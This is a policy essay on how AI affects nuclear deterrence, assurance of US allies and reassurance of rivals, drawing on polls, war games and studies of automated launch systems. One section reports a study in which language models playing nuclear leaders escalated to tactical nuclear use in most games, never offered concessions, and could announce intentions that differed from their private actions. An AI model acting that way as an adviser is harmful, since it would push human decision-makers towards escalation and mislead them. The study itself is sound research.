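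"Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive to the rival through openness, shared technology or deliberate vulnerability. Sharing technology could strengthen the rival's forces, which would somewhat weaken deterrence and alarm the allies nearest to China. But Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project might reassure Beijing even without Chinese members, if Chinese leaders believed America's allies would be a moderating influence. Those allies would gain a say in how the United States used AI, much as NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave members a say in nuclear policy. This is one of the few ideas that could both assure allies and reassure China, though China might simply see a stronger coalition against it.

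Mueller warns that a state cannot have both full protection and the vulnerability that reassures others. Some supporters of MAIM would keep American AI projects exposed to sabotage and observation. Delaney notes that these supporters would have reason to build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and to avoid the tightest computer security, so that rivals could see what the projects were doing. Allies that relied on American AI for their defence would then have to accept that China could interrupt it.

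RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever pace it takes, rather than to win the race. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when forces that could ride out an attack steadied the rivalry by giving leaders less reason to hurry.

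Resilience takes little away from deterrence and gives China little to fear. The countermeasures need more care, because a system that protects American submarines from AI-equipped hunters is purely reassuring, while one that finds Chinese launchers before they fire is a form of damage limitation. Allies would also want to know whether they were protected. If only American networks and data centres could survive an attack, Tokyo and Seoul would face a new version of the decoupling problem, because they would be exposed while the United States was safe.

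## What allies gain and lose from their protector's AI advantage

Assurance has received less study than deterrence or reassurance in writing on AI. Perry World House, for example, has begun a project on AI and nuclear risk that will consider what Beijing and Washington might accept and what the other nuclear powers think. That list leaves out countries that rely on another country's nuclear weapons, even though an ally that stops trusting its protector can try to build its own.

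### How an AI lead could make the promise more believable

If AI helps the United States destroy or intercept an enemy's missiles, a president risks less by defending an ally. A South Korean poll gives a rough idea of how much this could reassure allies. *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, reports a February 2026 survey of 1,000 people. In the survey, 59.1 per cent thought the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on South Korea. When the question added "even if it means risking its own security", the figure fell to 49.5 per cent.

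About ten per cent of respondents believed the American promise until the pollsters mentioned the danger to Americans. A shield over American cities might win them over. Another 41 per cent did not expect retaliation, or were unsure, even before the pollsters mentioned any danger, and a shield would give them little reason to change their minds. The estimate is crude, because some respondents must have had the danger in mind from the start. It also concerns North Korea, and AI would remove less of the danger from China, which would probably keep enough weapons to retaliate.

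Better conventional defence might help allies more. If AI let Japanese and American forces find and sink an invasion fleet sooner, China would have less reason to expect a quick victory, and an American president would be less likely to face a nuclear decision. The American promise would depend less on whether the president would risk losing a city. Short-range anti-ship weapons also would not threaten China's second-strike force.

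Allies' conventional weapons can also be dangerous. Van Hooft expects several allies to acquire precise missiles that could carry out limited counterforce strikes, and he notes that such missiles often share command networks with nuclear ones, so a rival could misread their use. South Korea already has a conventional "three-axis" system for missile defence, pre-emptive strikes and punishment. AI that located North Korean launchers would make pre-emption more workable, and Seoul might be able to order it without waiting for Washington. This would ease South Korean fears of abandonment, but it would give North Korea a reason to fire early.

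### How the same lead could weaken it

About 28,500 American troops are in South Korea, partly to make America's promise to defend the country believable, since Americans would be at risk from the start of a war. AI-guided drones and long-range missiles could do some of the troops' work from ships or from Guam, which would be safer for Americans but make it easier for Washington to stay out of a war. Van Hooft notes that Cold War allies took any shift of American forces between regions as a sign of decoupling.

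However, AI also gives the United States new reasons to care about some allies. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A president would hesitate to abandon a country whose factories supply American data centres. This protection would fade if the United States learned to make these products itself, and it doesn't extend to allies that don't supply them, such as Poland.

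An AI lead could also increase allies' fears of entrapment. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a Yomiuri newspaper poll found that 67 per cent of Japanese opposed sending their forces to the region, according to the South China Morning Post's *Most Japanese oppose helping Trump fight his war* (2026). The Asan Institute reports that Washington wants its forces in South Korea to be ready for missions beyond the peninsula. In a war over Taiwan, this could make South Korean bases a target. AI did not cause either worry, but a president who expected an AI advantage to last only a year or two would have a reason to confront a rival before it ended, and allies would share the consequences.

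Allies would also have to rely on software they could not inspect. In July 2023 an American missile submarine docked at Busan, where South Koreans could see it. The United States could not display a system for finding launchers in the same way, because a demonstration would reveal little about how it would perform in a real war. If a defence network had too few interceptors for an incoming salvo, its software would have to choose which missiles to stop, and South Korea would want to know whether Seoul ranked above or below the American base at Pyeongtaek.

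Finally, a rival's build-up could cancel the protector's gain and leave the ally worse off than before. If China responded to an American shield by building more missiles of every range, Japan would face more shorter-range missiles.

### Allied confidence in 2025 and 2026

The polls differ in their questions and methods, so comparing them directly is risky. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 South Koreans in late August 2026. The *2025 Global Survey on Korean Unification* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, asked people in several allied countries whether they trusted the American nuclear guarantee, or "nuclear umbrella". Japanese views on acquiring nuclear weapons come from Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

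| Survey | Date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute, South Korea | 7–11 February 2026 | Should South Korea develop nuclear weapons? | 80% support, 14.3% oppose |
| Asan Institute, South Korea | 7–11 February 2026 | The same, if it could lead American troops to leave | 52.2% support, 34.9% oppose |
| The Korea Times, reporting Gallup Korea | 25–27 August 2026 | Should South Korea possess nuclear weapons independently? | 65% agree, 30% oppose |
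| Jiji Press, Japan | January 2026 | Do you agree with an official who said Japan should possess nuclear weapons? | 16.7% agree, 62.6% disagree |
| Lee and colleagues, Japan | 11–18 August 2025 | Do you trust the United States to retaliate with a nuclear strike if an enemy attacks your country with a nuclear weapon? | 29.2% trust |
| Lee and colleagues, Poland | 11–18 August 2025 | The same | 48.6% trust |
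| Lee and colleagues, South Korea | 2025, from a separate survey | The same | 71.3% trust |

The 71.3 per cent figure for South Korea comes from face-to-face interviews, while the figures for Japan and Poland come from web panels. In March 2025, Asan asked South Koreans a different question and found that only 48.9 per cent expected American nuclear retaliation. The 15-point gap between Asan and Gallup on nuclear weapons may likewise reflect wording and method as much as any change in opinion.

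Researchers disagree about why so many South Koreans want nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Asan Institute attributed it to anxiety about North Korea and a gradual loss of trust in the American guarantee. Lee and colleagues found a high level of trust and infer that distrust is not the cause. The most recent data support their view. Between 2025 and 2026, Asan's measure of confidence in American retaliation rose by ten points, but support for a South Korean bomb also rose, from 76.2 to 80 per cent. Evidence from Japan also supports their view, since its public has the least trust of those in the table and little desire for nuclear weapons. An AI advance that made South Koreans more confident in the United States might therefore do little to reduce their interest in a bomb.

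Many South Koreans seem to want their own nuclear weapons in addition to the alliance. In the Asan poll, 97.1 per cent thought the alliance would remain necessary, and support for nuclear weapons fell by nearly 28 percentage points when the question mentioned that American troops might leave. Washington's ability to withdraw its troops is therefore still one of its best tools for keeping South Korea non-nuclear, though it is less effective under a president who seems eager to withdraw them anyway.

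In a survey by ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, most Japanese respondents thought the United States would probably intervene militarily if North Korea, Russia or China attacked Japan. But in a survey by Lee and colleagues, fewer than a third trusted the United States to launch a nuclear strike. If the Japanese public expects conventional help but doubts nuclear help, AI that improved conventional defence would strengthen the part of the guarantee that people already believe.

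The Japanese government has gone further than its public. Since the 1960s, Japan has followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in August 2026 that her government "firmly maintains" them, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles* (2026). In October she told parliament that there was room to discuss their wording in the security documents Japan plans to revise by the end of the year, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that by November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Ifri (2026) adds that interest in nuclear sharing with the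 United States is growing, although Japan officially rejects it.

### The Washington Declaration and its consultative group

In April 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Yoon Suk Yeol issued the Washington Declaration, which created the Nuclear Consultative Group. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes two purposes, to strengthen deterrence of North Korea and to convince South Korea that the American guarantee was credible so that it would not seek its own nuclear weapons. Seoul gained a voice in planning and gave Washington a written commitment to stay non-nuclear.

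The declaration's effect on public confidence did not last long. An August 2024 poll of 1,006 South Koreans found that 47.4 per cent disagreed that the American guarantee was enough to counter North Korea's nuclear threat, while 41.2 per cent trusted it. Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* describes this as a marked shift from a year earlier.

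The group has survived a change of president in both countries. It held its fifth meeting in December 2025, the first of Donald Trump's second term. The statement from that meeting left out the North Korean nuclear threat, but the two governments restored the reference after the sixth meeting in June 2026 and named the denuclearization of North Korea as a shared goal, according to Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*. Allied officials read such wording closely for signs that Washington is losing interest.

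China has criticized nuclear cooperation between South Korea and the United States, and South Korea's foreign ministry defended it in June (The Korea Times' *S. Korea defends extended deterrence cooperation with US, urges China's constructive role* (2026)). Even consultation therefore weakens reassurance somewhat, though far less than the THAAD deployment did.

### Doubts about American politics

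Allies' recent anxiety stems mostly from American politics and very little from AI. Van Hooft argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the protector's political commitment and less by the balance of warheads and missiles. Besides the quarrels over Greenland and Iran, he points to the end of American aid to Ukraine in 2025, tariffs on allies and a 2026 defence strategy that ranks Europe third, after the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific. Under that strategy, the United States keeps its nuclear guarantee but expects Europeans to provide most of their own conventional defence. That would leave fewer American troops at risk in Europe, making the nuclear promise harder to believe.

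Some of the doubts are older than Trump. Cronin says this of Asia in *Asia's Nuclear Reckoning and the Crisis of US Deterrence*, and adds that allies also worry about growing Chinese and North Korean arsenals. One South Korean defence researcher estimates that North Korea has more than 100 warheads, while the usual estimate is about 50. A majority of South Koreans has supported their country having its own nuclear weapons in every Asan poll since 2010, long before AI could have been a reason.

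A better American AI system would not resolve these doubts, because an ally that fears a president will not want to help gains little from learning that he could help more safely.

### France's forward deterrence

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, President Emmanuel Macron said that he had ordered an increase in France's nuclear warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). France had kept its arsenal below 300 since 2008, and it will no longer publish the number. Under "forward deterrence", allies can take part in French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces, and France may temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. Macron listed Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark, and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* later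 added Norway.

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) ruled out sharing with allies the decision to use nuclear weapons, the planning or the definition of France's vital interests. He also said there would be no guarantee in the strict sense, because a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear use and make France more predictable to its adversaries. Allies usually want more certainty than this. Kennedy asked de Gaulle why the Germans should believe in French protection, and that question still has no full answer.

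France's plan to spread aircraft across Europe should be more believable to its allies because France also benefits from it. Macron said that dispersing the aircraft like an "archipelago" would complicate an enemy's calculations and give French forces more room.

The first reason Macron gave for a larger arsenal was that competitors' defences were improving, though he did not mention AI. He said that Russia and China were developing increasingly sophisticated defences and that the United States was following the same logic with Golden Dome. Better defences weaken small arsenals most, so France would have to worry if Russia copied American advances in AI-guided missile defence, even though an ally had made them. The defence ministry insists that offence will always beat defence, but France is building more warheads.

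*La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) reports that European partners received the speech well. Macron also presented the plan as a way to prevent proliferation, since Europeans who feel safer have less reason to seek their own nuclear weapons. But the plan makes it harder to reassure Russia, because Russian planners will have to guess the size of the French arsenal and where the aircraft might be.

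### How allied weapons would affect rivals

Van Hooft explains why China and Russia might regret the end of American guarantees, which they have long criticized. Those guarantees helped persuade West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and others to give up or never start nuclear programmes. Without them, van Hooft expects three kinds of proliferation: new nuclear states, existing nuclear states such as France taking on new responsibilities, and conventional missiles that can do some of what nuclear weapons do. All three could strengthen deterrence, but they would also make it harder for China and Russia to know what to expect.

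He expects more countries to hedge by making technical preparations and stopping there for now, rather than rush to build bombs, which a government could hardly do undetected. Allies that buy precise conventional missiles will already have a way to deliver warheads if they later decide to build them.

Hedging may be enough to alarm a rival. Cronin cites a Chinese report calling Japan a "potential nuclear threat", although Japan has no weapons programme. He thinks revising the three principles would prepare the ground for rapid weaponization. That seems too strong for the change Tokyo is considering, which would allow American weapons into Japan. They would stay under American control and might remove a reason for Japan to build its own. Beijing may not see much difference, because the weapons would be equally close to China.

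If South Korea or Japan built a bomb, Washington would find it harder to reassure China. Washington could limit its own forces, but it could not promise how either ally would use its own weapons. Chinese planners would have to judge the intentions of another government, with its own crises and elections. The new arsenal would also be small at first, and small arsenals are the most exposed to AI-assisted searches. Its owner would feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, while North Korea or China might be tempted to destroy the arsenal before it grew.

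If allies could deter attacks with their own nuclear arsenals, Washington would, in principle, have less need for counterforce and missile defence, which alarm China and Russia. But van Hooft expects the United States to invest in more technology to make up for perceived gaps in deterrence, and AI would be an obvious choice. A rival would then face both allied weapons and American efforts to find its missiles. Its build-up in response would give allies further reason to doubt the American guarantee.

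### What allies know about American AI

Allies do not have equal access to American AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let Japan, South Korea, Germany and 15 other partners buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions but capped sales to most other countries. The capped group included Poland and the Baltic states, which are among the NATO members most exposed to Russia, and Polish ministers objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. American officials had designed it to control the spread of computing power, not with nuclear guarantees in mind, but a government that already doubts its protector may see any such ranking as a sign of how much its protector values it.

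An ally with access to chips and commercial models would still know little about the military software it depended on. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American companies' models before their release, but testing a chatbot reveals little about a system for tracking launchers. This could become a problem in South Korea, where President Lee Jae-myung has vowed to regain wartime control of the country's troops from the United States before his term ends in 2030, according to The Korea Times. If those troops relied on American AI for warning and targets, he would command them without being able to check the information behind his orders.

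The Nuclear Consultative Group is the natural place to discuss this. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) lists the group's work as information sharing, consultation in a nuclear crisis, combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear ones, exercises, messaging and risk reduction. AI is not on the list, but the two governments signed guidelines for protecting the group's information, which they would need before sharing anything sensitive about AI.

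At a summit on military AI hosted by South Korea in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States and allies, endorsed a document calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their endorsement does not show whether allies would trust the American guarantee more or less if AI advised the president. An ally might hope that better information would help a president act in time, but it might also fear that a precise forecast of American deaths would persuade a president not to act.

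The Asan and Korea Institute for National Unification surveys include no questions about AI, but researchers could adapt them cheaply. They could divide 2,000 South Koreans into four groups of 500. The first group would read nothing. The second would read that an American AI system could destroy most North Korean missiles before launch. The third would read the same, but also that South Korean officers could not inspect the system. The fourth would read that China had enlarged its arsenal in response to the system. All four would then answer Asan's two questions about American retaliation. The margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about six points, so the survey could detect a difference as large as the ten-point gap in the Asan poll.

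Officials matter more than the public here, and a war game would suit them better. American and South Korean officials held the first table-top simulation of their Nuclear Consultative Group in September 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024). A university could run a public version in which retired officials play the same crisis twice, once with an AI system that both allies can examine and once with one that only the Americans can. If former Chinese officials also took part, the organizers could see whether the version that South Koreans found more comforting also worried the Chinese more.

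## Automated warning, advice and launch

AI could affect deterrence, assurance and reassurance even if it never helped anyone find or intercept a missile, because governments can also use it in deciding whether to fire their own. They could use it in early-warning systems to judge whether an attack is under way, and in decision-support systems to summarize intelligence and compare a leader's options in a crisis. They could also let it retaliate without waiting for an order. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from CNA, an American research organization that advises the armed forces, concludes that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending partly on how it changes the behaviour of the people who work with it.

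| Use of AI | Deterrence of rivals | Assurance of allies | Reassurance of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Stronger, since a surprise attack is less likely to succeed | Stronger, if allies see the same data | Stronger if false alarms become rarer, weaker if leaders become quicker to fire |
| Advice to leaders | Stronger if leaders decide in time, weaker if they distrust the advice and hesitate | Uncertain, since allies cannot check what the software recommends | Weaker if the advice makes a first strike look feasible |
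| Automated retaliation | Stronger against a strike on the leadership | Less fear of abandonment, more fear of entrapment | Weaker, since a software fault could start a war |

### Warning

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction, because the number of missiles was oddly low and Soviet radars had not picked them up. He correctly reported a false alarm. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, who retold the story in War on the Rocks in 2024, argue that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov relied on.

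AI could make warning more accurate, because it can process far more sensor data than people can in the few minutes available, but a more accurate system is not always safer. Suppose leaders think there is a one in 10,000 chance of an attack on any given day of a crisis. Their warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 9 per cent. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. False alarms would be a tenth as frequent, but leaders who would have ignored an alarm that was usually wrong might act on one that is right half the time. Better warning could therefore make an accidental war more likely if it persuaded a government to launch on warning.

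Developers also have no real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so they must use simulations or indirect signs, both of which reflect what the developers already believe. The Soviet Union ran into this problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive, and that this bias contributed to their alarm over Able Archer.

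Even so, warning is the use of AI that best serves deterrence, assurance and reassurance. Clear warning gives a government more time to think and data to share with its allies, and it makes the government less likely to attack a rival by mistake. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to exchange warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

### Advice

A leader who asks an AI system for advice can err by trusting it too much or too little. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons concentrates on the first error, which researchers call automation bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), however, describes a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human advisers than in machines. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) The exercise suggests that officials may not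 hand their judgement to software as readily as critics fear, though people who use a system daily for years may come to trust it more than players who meet it in a game.

The same study warns that an attacker who corrupts the data behind an AI system could cause either paralysis or unintended escalation. Distrust of the system could also weaken deterrence, because a president who suspects tampering may hesitate when a warning is real.

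The advice that matters most for reassurance is an estimate of how many enemy weapons a first strike would destroy. A precise figure such as 97 per cent, even one based on guesses, might remove the American uncertainty that Wu Riqiang thought protected China.

### Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for automating part of a nuclear launch, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that, once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The system was only semi-automated because a person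 still made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

The Soviet Union built Dead Hand because it feared that Pershing II and similar weapons could kill the leaders in Moscow before they could order retaliation. The system may also have made those weapons a little less dangerous. Leaders who believe that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, and Dead Hand reacted to an actual explosion, not to a radar signal. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American president who did not know about it.

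*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that doubts its force might be tempted to automate launch. Suppose 60 of its 600 warheads would survive a first strike, but there is only an even chance that anyone could order their launch. On average, it can expect to fire 30. If an automated system raised the chance of a launch to 95 per cent, the average would rise to 57. Without automation, the state would need 1,140 warheads to get the same result, and the extra 540 would cost much more than software and take longer to install.

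American progress in counterforce could thus push a rival towards automation. The United States would be better able to limit damage, and would perhaps have assured its allies, but a fault in a foreign computer might then destroy an American city. Cutting a rival's leaders off from communications would also become more dangerous. Dead Hand treats loss of contact with leaders as a sign that they are dead, which is one of its conditions for launch.

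### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed that the United States consider building a Dead Hand of its own. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less time to respond to an attack, and that deterrence would fail if an enemy believed it could destroy the American command system before the president gave an order. They suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and they have since renewed the proposal.

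Lowther and McGiffin are right that leaders have less time to decide. But a strike on Washington would not disarm the United States, because its missile submarines would survive and could retaliate days later. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to military commanders in various circumstances. The country has therefore already handled this problem without a machine. The case for a Dead Hand is stronger for a state with a small arsenal and a vulnerable capital, though such a state may also be the least able to test the software properly.

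Critics also point to failures in other automated systems. Faulty flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before anyone could stop it. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike cannot be undone. Hackers might also trigger or disable an automated system. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, want to keep a "human in the loop" for targeting and launch, meaning that a person must approve the action before it happens.

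### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, but an aggressor could use it too. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz ask what would happen if Russia invaded a NATO member and then put a computer in charge of punishing anyone who intervened. Nuclear threats of this kind are normally hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

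Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia. In one version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. In another, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack, and he kept the decision for himself. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants who read either nuclear threat also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

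They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether Britain should join NATO in defying it. The table compares the automated threat with one that Putin controlled himself.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of nuclear use by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
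| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% for both | About 9 points lower | No significant difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |

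The 2023 text said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys in case it had exaggerated the effect. Because they could recruit so few MPs, they showed each one both nuclear threats, in random order, while each member of the public saw only one.

Oddly, automation made MPs less willing to defy Putin but didn't make them think he was more likely to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and so chosen the safer course, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either. The numbers are also small, since nine per cent of 117 is only about ten people.

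The experiment suggests that an automated threat probably has somewhat more coercive power than the same threat under human control. But participants knew that the system was switched on, whereas a real British cabinet would have to rely on Putin's word and uncertain intelligence. It would also face pressure from allies and a changing battlefield.

Coercive threats weaken reassurance, though most of the damage comes from threatening nuclear use at all. Compared with the vague warning, both nuclear threats in the 2023 survey made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for higher military spending and opposition to nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to these reactions, perhaps because fear of Russia was already so high, but it did increase fear of an accident. Automation might therefore have fewer drawbacks for a government that wants to coerce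 its rivals than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected, which is worrying.

Estonia would be among the losers in this scenario. Across the two nuclear threats in the first survey, 45 per cent of the public supported using missiles and aircraft to defend it, compared with 54 per cent after the vague warning. If Estonians expected their allies to react this way, Russian automation would weaken their confidence in NATO even if Russia never attacked.

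### War games with people

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran one of the first war games on this subject for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. According to Junichi Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's AI system ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side could not understand why. Chinese submarines then sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and China shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting the submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the American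 and Japanese fleets, which withdrew.

Fukuda suggests that China's attacks on unmanned equipment may have seemed low-risk because they killed nobody, but they led to the first deaths and then to the missile attack. Players also switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which is a milder version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. But it also found that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones might not look like a weaker commitment, which slightly eases the worry that drones would make allies feel abandoned.

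No one used nuclear weapons in the RAND game. It was a single, exploratory game whose players were guessing at technology that did not yet exist, so it can illustrate how a conflict could escalate but not how likely escalation is.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two more controlled exercises, run in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power, in a crisis with another, Purple, over a small state allied to Green. The researchers scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated in every game, from a dispute to limited strikes and then to conventional attacks on Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases. They randomly assigned players to two groups, only one of which knew how much Purple relied on AI.

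What players knew about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to how they responded to the opening crisis, which parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS goes too far in taking this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, because a test on two groups of about 14 people would probably miss anything but a very large effect. If half of one group chose an option, the test would probably detect a difference only if nearly all or almost none of the other group chose it. The game also varied only what players knew about Purple's AI, and none of them had to decide how far to trust an AI adviser of their own.

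The only significant difference came in the last round. Players who did not know how much AI Purple used chose a more aggressive conventional response, which some described as escalating to de-escalate. Players who did know chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. With so few players and several comparisons, this could be chance. But it fits the idea that secrecy about AI makes a crisis worse, and it gives governments a reason to tell rivals something about how they use AI.

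### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, instead of people, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

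On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose at the same time. Each announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

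Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones aimed at military targets) in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender.

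After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent stepped back only 25 per cent of the time, and after the use of nuclear weapons only 18 per cent. When two copies of Claude played each other, each had good reason to believe what the other said, and nuclear weapons had been used by the fourth turn. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict as well as prevent one.

A model's behaviour could also change sharply with the scenario. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a time limit and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot. But a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

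The simulations are poor evidence of how human leaders would behave. Governments have gone through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon in war, while the models used them in most games. Every game also had a winner, which a real nuclear war might not, and the models had no citizens whose lives were at risk. Payne notes that earlier research also found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He argues that simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against what they know about human reasoning. A War on the Rocks article makes a similar case for AI players in war games generally.

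The results are more relevant to AI advisers. A president who asked one of these models for options in a crisis might get a confident case for escalation and no case for compromise. Later models have since replaced all three, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers newer questions, such as how models handle proliferation and arms control. Armed forces would also train and instruct a model for its task before using it, but an ally would still want to know whether they had tested it under a deadline.

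### Pledges of human control

The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to do the same. China partly did so that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later the US Congress wrote into its annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

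Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It would also have the most to explain, because it has the Dead Hand. Wider agreements do not include this commitment either. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that the February 2023 version of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI recommended human involvement in all nuclear decisions. The revised text, which other governments endorsed from November, left this out. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to raise the matter with Moscow.

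The American pledge also covers more than the Lima statement. It includes the information that reaches a president, so it bears on warning and advice, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could keep that promise and still let software decide whether a radar signal was a missile, leaving Xi a few minutes to accept or reject its judgment. Depp and Scharre warn that simply having a person in the loop is not enough.

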